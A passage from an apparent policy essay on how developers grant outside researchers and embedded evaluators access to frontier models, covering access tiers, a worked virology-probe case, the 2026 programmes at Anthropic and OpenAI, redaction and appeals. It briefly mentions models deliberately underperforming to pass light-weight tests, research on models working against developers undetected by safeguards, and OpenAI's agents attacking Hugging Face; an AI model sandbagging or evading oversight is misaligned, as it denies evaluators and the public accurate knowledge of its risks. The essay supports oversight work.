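Still, the programmes show that a company can vet outsiders under standing rules and give their accounts different permissions. A developer could use the same checks to decide which researchers may use an interface for reading a model's activations. But it would need to check more than identity, because fraudsters have already abused Anthropic's schemes for researchers.

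### A university team asks for activations

In an invented case, four university researchers want activations from a closed model that outperforms human experts on practical virology questions. The public can use the model, with filters on biology. The researchers want to know whether the activations differ between harmless requests and dangerous ones that are innocently worded, because such a signal could improve the filters. They have 50,000 prompts, each labelled as dangerous or harmless.

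The developer starts at AL1 to find out what the team can learn by prompting the model. It gives the team the raw chain of thought and switches off the biology filter so that every prompt reaches the model. AL1 also includes a helpful-only version, but the developer withholds it because the team is studying how the model interprets requests and doesn't need dangerous answers. The model refuses the openly dangerous prompts but answers many of the disguised ones. The developer now has a specific reason to grant access beyond AL1, because the team can't tell from the answers whether the model missed the danger or recognised it and helped anyway.

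The published scales differ at AL2. Charnock and colleagues count a partial view of activations as grey-box access but leave it out of AL2, whereas Hurel and colleagues include "selected activations" at that level. The developer follows Hurel and colleagues and offers a probe through a research API, so only about 100 kilobytes of scores leave its systems. The raw activations could fill about 164 gigabytes, if each prompt had 200 tokens and the layer had 8,192 activations of two bytes each. The developer refuses the fine-tuning that AL2 would normally include, because it could remove the model's refusals and wouldn't help answer the team's question.

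The probe separates dangerous prompts from harmless ones quite well. But it may be reacting to the names of viruses, and even a real signal might have no effect on the model's behaviour. To find out, the team wants to suppress the signal and see whether the model refuses less often. This step requires AL3 and is the riskiest, because if the experiment works, the altered model may answer dangerous questions much as a helpful-only version would.

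The developer allows the experiment on a separate copy of the model, on its own premises. Software marks each answer as a refusal or an attempt to help, and the team sees only the totals. The developer withholds the training data and its collection of adversarial prompts, which are also part of AL3 but irrelevant to this experiment.

| Step | Controls | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
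| AL1 | Named logins with two-step checks and automatic expiry, logging with the team's permission | If the team wanted to measure how much the model could help an attacker, it might need a version that doesn't refuse biology questions |
| AL2 | An interface limited to training and running probes, a cap on outgoing data, a security check on the university | If an open-weight model were equally capable in biology, the team could do most of this step without the developer |
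| AL3 | Background checks, a supervised room, a copy that the developer deletes afterwards, an agreed delay before publishing sensitive details | If the developer had no suitable room, its own staff could run the team's code and return the totals |

Most of these controls come from Hurel and colleagues' list, but their advice to log sessions could conflict with the EU Code. If the team counted as an outside evaluator under the Code, the developer would need the team's permission before storing the prompts. The Code also requires background checks on contractors who might get access to unreleased weights, and its provision for evaluator access doesn't override this.

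At every step the developer granted only part of a level. Even ten separate yes-or-no permissions allow 1,024 combinations, and three fixed levels cover only three of them. The levels are useful as a shared vocabulary and a starting point for negotiation. If the developer had treated them as fixed packages, it would have had to give this team a helpful-only model it never asked for or refuse it the activations it needed.

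### Knowing the danger before measuring it

In the invented case, the developer already knew that the model was strong in biology. Finding that out about a new model may require deep access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says access should be proportional to a system's perceived risk before the audit, and Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 after a significant jump in capability. Both rules depend on an earlier, shallower test.

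Suppose ten of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a quick test catches seven of them. Researchers would then get only shallow access to the other three. If those three passed because they hid their abilities, they are the models that most need to be fine-tuned or have their activations examined. In Taylor and colleagues' blind test, auditors declared the model Cedar fit to deploy before fine-tuning, so it would have been among the missed models.

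The EU Code has the same weakness in its exemption for models that are at least as safe as an earlier one. A model can qualify partly by scoring no higher than the earlier model on "light-weight" benchmarks, which it could do by deliberately underperforming. The exemption also depends on whether the developer foresees any new way for the model to cause harm and knows of any relevant differences between the two models, but a developer can only report differences it has noticed.

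As a partial solution, Toh and Jain suggest that a system could be placed one tier higher until there is evidence that it is safe. This is cautious for ordinary users, because a higher tier means less access. For evaluators the rule has to be reversed, so that they get more access when a system's safety is uncertain.

A developer could therefore give AL2 access to every major new model, and AL3 where its controls allow, to a few evaluators it already trusts, whatever the quick tests show. It could then use their findings to set the terms of access for everyone else. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, which would be too expensive for every small update but seems modest for a major release compared with the harm from misjudging the model.

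### Can anyone score trust?

Trustworthiness includes competence, care with security, and honesty, and a researcher can be strong in one and weak in another. The qualifications in the EU Code are mostly signs of competence. A PhD suggests that someone can run the test, but it is little evidence that they will keep a password safe and almost none that they are honest.

A team's lowest score is a better guide to its trustworthiness than its average, for the same reason that Toh and Jain use the highest rating for danger. Suppose a developer gives the university team nine out of ten for competence, nine for honesty and three for security. The average is seven, but the team's competence and honesty wouldn't stop an attacker who stole its login from misusing the model.

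Good controls can reduce how much a developer needs to trust researchers. If the team works in the developer's supervised room, its university's weak network hardly matters, so the security score of three need not rule the team out. The room protects less against a dishonest researcher, who can still remember what they see there. The developer can reduce that risk by limiting what appears on the screen, as it did when it showed the team only totals.

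Expertise is harder to score because it counts both for and against an applicant. An experienced virologist is unusually able both to judge whether a model's answer would work and to use it. Rejecting virologists would ruin many biological tests. The developer could instead have the virologist write the questions and marking guide in advance, and have its own cleared biologists read the answers. The virologist could not then follow up on a surprising answer, so for an open-ended test the developer might have to let them read the answers with someone else in the room.

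## What are the objections to letting developers decide who gets access?

A developer that chooses its own evaluators has a conflict of interest. It earns money from releasing a model, and a critical report could delay the release, worry investors or attract regulators. Published access tiers don't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide who qualifies, and at present that is usually the developer.

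The best general defence of letting developers decide is that they have to answer for what happens. According to RUSI, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. If an independent panel had just given a British evaluator access, Anthropic, not the panel, would have had to cut the evaluator off or defy the order. Developers also know their own systems best, and no other body is ready to take over these decisions.

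These are good reasons for a developer to control how outsiders reach its models, but weaker reasons for it to choose the outsiders or control what they publish. The embedded-evaluator programmes of 2026 gave developers some of both kinds of control.

### What the companies promised in September

Anthropic's chief executive made the first pledge on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed the company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators such as METR. The team would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that Anthropic promised desks, company laptops and the same permissions as its internal risk team.

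Amodei said this was necessary because, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls that line the most important admission in Amodei's essay.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised access like an employee's the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a looser pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

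Six days after the first pledges, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company and have full control over what they write.
2. Each company hosts several evaluation organisations and lets them publish their disagreements.
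3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and the company can redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons.
4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

Some signatories run or work for organisations that would get this access, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest too. But the conditions would also restrict evaluators, for example by barring them from doing other significant business with the company.

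### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will study whether models could work against their developers undetected by OpenAI's safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, and Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

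The table compares the Forum's conditions with the three arrangements whose terms are best documented.

| | Forum's conditions | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to highly privileged staff | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Length | Not specified | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
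| Editorial control | Evaluator | METR | Apollo, with limits on using what employees tell it | Transluce, but with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Time-limited, for listed reasons | Any non-public information, in METR's November reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Openness about limits | Full terms of access | Whether redactions affected the findings | The conditions and the effect of redactions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect |

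Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a sharper critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could easily deter an employee from sharing bad news, especially after OpenAI's disputed dismissals of three safety staff in October.

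OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet. It said it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners. He concludes that it may satisfy the White House Accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because few people would call someone an employee if they had no Slack account and needed permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

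A narrow assessment can still involve a lot of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment at Anthropic this autumn took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, their assessment will take about 100 person-weeks. With that much time, Apollo could learn more about its one subject than a small team with broad access to the company could.

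### Can a developer pick friendly evaluators?

Suppose five qualified evaluators would each miss a certain danger with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If someone picks one at random, the average chance of missing it is 30%. If the developer picks the most lenient, the chance is 50%. But if the developer has to use two, and they make mistakes independently, even the two most lenient would both miss it only

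0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

of the time. Requiring a second evaluator can therefore help more than taking the choice away from the developer. This works only if both examine the same question and the public can read both reports. OpenAI's four partners have mostly separate tasks, so they won't check each other much.

All four look competent, but their financial ties to developers vary. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and METR took none from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but under this arrangement it is more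 like a specialist supplier than an outside check.

Anthropic has a similar problem with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's business includes helping companies and governments deploy AI, so it could profit when they adopt a model it has evaluated. The announcement came out on the same day as the Forum's letter, whose signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how much other work it does with Anthropic, and that figure should be public.

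Developers can reply that a strict rule against industry ties would exclude much of the available expertise. They also have a good precedent for vetting individuals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that countries must consent to each nuclear inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them, partly to protect industrial secrets. OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest is therefore not unusual. That right would be harder to misuse if OpenAI had to give Transluce a reason for each rejection.

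### Can a developer withdraw access after criticism?

Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The US banking regulator keeps a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant. Both do so under the law, whereas the "ongoing" access that Anthropic grants depends on Anthropic's own decision.

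The threat of losing access can have an effect even if the developer never acts on it. METR's staff were aware of this risk when they wrote about the Hugging Face attack.

Retaliation would also be hard to recognise. The UK's AISI published an embarrassing account of Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in August, and Anthropic later declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. This is not evidence of retaliation, since a company can have many reasons to skip a test, but outsiders have no good way to tell an ordinary refusal from a punishment.

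The November reports are some evidence on the other side. Anthropic let METR tell the public that its models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, and let it complain openly about redactions in a second report on the same day. A better test will be whether Anthropic still gives METR access in a year.

Developers do need to be able to cut off access quickly, for instance when someone steals an evaluator's login. An agreement could allow this while requiring the developer to restore access or explain itself publicly within a few days. Transluce has arranged to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which helps with smaller disputes. An evaluator could do the same if a developer ended the whole project early.

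### Who controls what the public reads?

News reports in October seemed to disagree about METR's freedom to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR's first big report, published three weeks later, showed how both could be true.

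METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

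So readers got the conclusion and a partial list of the redacted evidence, but they couldn't check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Being able to check matters more than usual here because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have preferred a different one.

The public still learned something it would not have learned otherwise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator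 implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was not false, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

OpenAI's September principles also restrict publication by giving a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, as Constantin reported. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own warnings, because repairs would not make that finding safer to publish.

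Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can prove it another way. Some of the most useful things employees know, such as why a team dropped a test, may never have been written down, so Apollo may have no other way to prove them. OpenAI can fairly argue that employees make mistakes and that one person's remark is not the company's position. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo considers this right essential to the pilot.

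The least justified rule stops Transluce from publishing any results on models OpenAI uses only internally. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. The public also can't test internal models for itself. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full findings and could act on them, but nobody outside would know what the committee had read.

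### When "security" means a trade secret

Anthropic said its redactions in METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related, because a rival that learned how Anthropic trains its models might win some of its customers and might also build dangerous models sooner. Anthropic can sincerely believe in the safety reason while benefiting commercially, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

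The Forum's signatories accept the commercial reason for redaction. Their list of acceptable grounds includes critical intellectual property, along with security, public safety, privacy and customers' information, but they add a time limit. That would help because a training trick may be common knowledge in a year, and the developer would then have to publish the passage or find a better reason to withhold it.

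Developers could also redact less. Where an exact figure would help a rival, they could publish a range, which might not. A second evaluator could read the redacted passages and report whether each one matched the reason given. Neither measure would disclose much, but METR found that it could not easily explain some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Developers can also reasonably worry that a court could order them to hand over written criticism of their systems. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a voluntary system exposes participating companies to legal risks like this, while those that refuse avoid them. This concern is a better reason to require every developer to take part than to let each one edit the evidence.

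### Do established organisations get all the places?

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it began working inside the company, and Apollo had worked with OpenAI on earlier research. A new organisation has no record of working with developers and may struggle to build one without access.

Developers have practical reasons for preferring people they know. Every embedded team needs vetting, laptops, workspace and staff to answer questions, and an inexperienced team could use all of this and find little. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests could also let newcomers contribute. A small group could write a test for an embedded team to run on models the group has no access to, and the developer would have no extra visitors to vet.

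Anthropic is widening its list somewhat. It is also working with SecureBio and says it is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face, whose systems were attacked by OpenAI's agents, might ask different questions from a safety laboratory. The Forum's signatories also want embedded evaluation to supplement access for independent researchers, not replace it. Otherwise, a developer could use the presence of one well-known evaluator as a reason to refuse everyone else access.

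### Project Glasswing and selection by purpose

A developer can also decide who gets access based on what people want to do with the model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives Claude Mythos to organisations that run critical software so they can find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Anthropic widened access in June.

The case for letting these organisations in first is strong. Anyone with access to Mythos could misuse its hacking ability, but a company that uses it to repair its own software also reduces the damage that hackers can do. A researcher who studies deception provides no such immediate protection.

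Safety researchers had reason to feel left out, however, and one reply to Nardo's July post on equal access proposed adding them to Glasswing.

Most of these researchers don't need the ability that makes Mythos dangerous. Someone who wants to use it to write code for experiments, or to study how it reasons, could do so with the hacking filters on. So although Glasswing's purpose justifies looser safeguards for software operators, it doesn't justify excluding safety researchers, who could have a separate programme with tighter filters. The operators are also more likely than small non-profits to become large customers. Nothing public shows that this influenced Anthropic's choices, but the possibility is a reason to publish the criteria for access.

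RUSI reports that even within the companies' access programmes, some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have or how freely they can test a model. It argues that the tiers themselves are less of a problem than the lack of published criteria and of any recourse for people denied the access they seek.

### Would governments be better gatekeepers?

Unlike METR, a government can require developers to grant access. But the American government's record in 2026 suggests it might misuse that power.

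The White House published an executive order setting up a "voluntary" government preview of certain models before any other trusted partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models it covers. Ten days later, the Commerce Secretary issued the order against Anthropic. Anthropic could not easily apply it to foreigners alone, so it suspended the two models for every customer, and foreign researchers lost access overnight regardless of how trustworthy they were.

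RUSI objects that decisions about access are moving into national security, where a small group makes them on terms that nobody else can see. The government then controls access alongside the developer, and access is no more open than before. The government could reply that it knows about threats that companies don't, and that publishing the threshold would tell adversaries which abilities worry it most. This may justify some secrecy about the threshold, but it doesn't explain why independent evaluators should have to wait until after the government for access, or why an order about foreign customers should treat a vetted foreign evaluator like any other foreign customer.

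The preview may not be very voluntary either. RUSI suggests that being a trusted partner could help a company win government contracts, and that a company already in dispute with Washington would find it hard to refuse. A developer that wants those contracts has a new conflict of interest when it decides who gets access next.

The European Union's approach is more open. Its AI Office has legal powers, set out publicly, to request information, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. These experts don't depend on the developer's goodwill. But developers are reluctant to give a regulator access, because it can use what it finds against them. The powers also exist to enforce the law, so they won't help an academic who only wants to understand how a model works.

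### Independent bodies and appeals

An independent body could accept applications for several developers at once and judge them all by the same published criteria. Toh and Jain want such bodies to assign the tiers they propose. The body could decide whether a researcher is qualified and whether the project is worthwhile, while the developer decided how to provide the access safely, which is the part it understands best. But nobody has settled who would pay for such a body or who would be liable for a leak, and a developer could ignore its decisions unless the law made them binding.

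An appeals panel would be easier to set up, because developers would still make the first decision. Transluce already has a version of this: it can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, then to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. That committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but not of OpenAI, and this route is for an evaluator that already has an agreement. An organisation that OpenAI turned away would need a panel outside the company.

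Appeals would also have to be quick. If a panel took two weeks to decide, a third of Transluce's six-week project would be over. The panel could handle disputes that arise during a project within a few days and take longer over rejected applications. Even if it couldn't overrule a developer, it could publish how many requests each company refused and how often the panel disagreed, which would make favouritism much easier to see.

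*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of legislation on frontier AI. An Illinois law already requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it. A national law that also left the hiring to developers would stop a company from excluding every evaluator, but would still let it choose the friendliest one.
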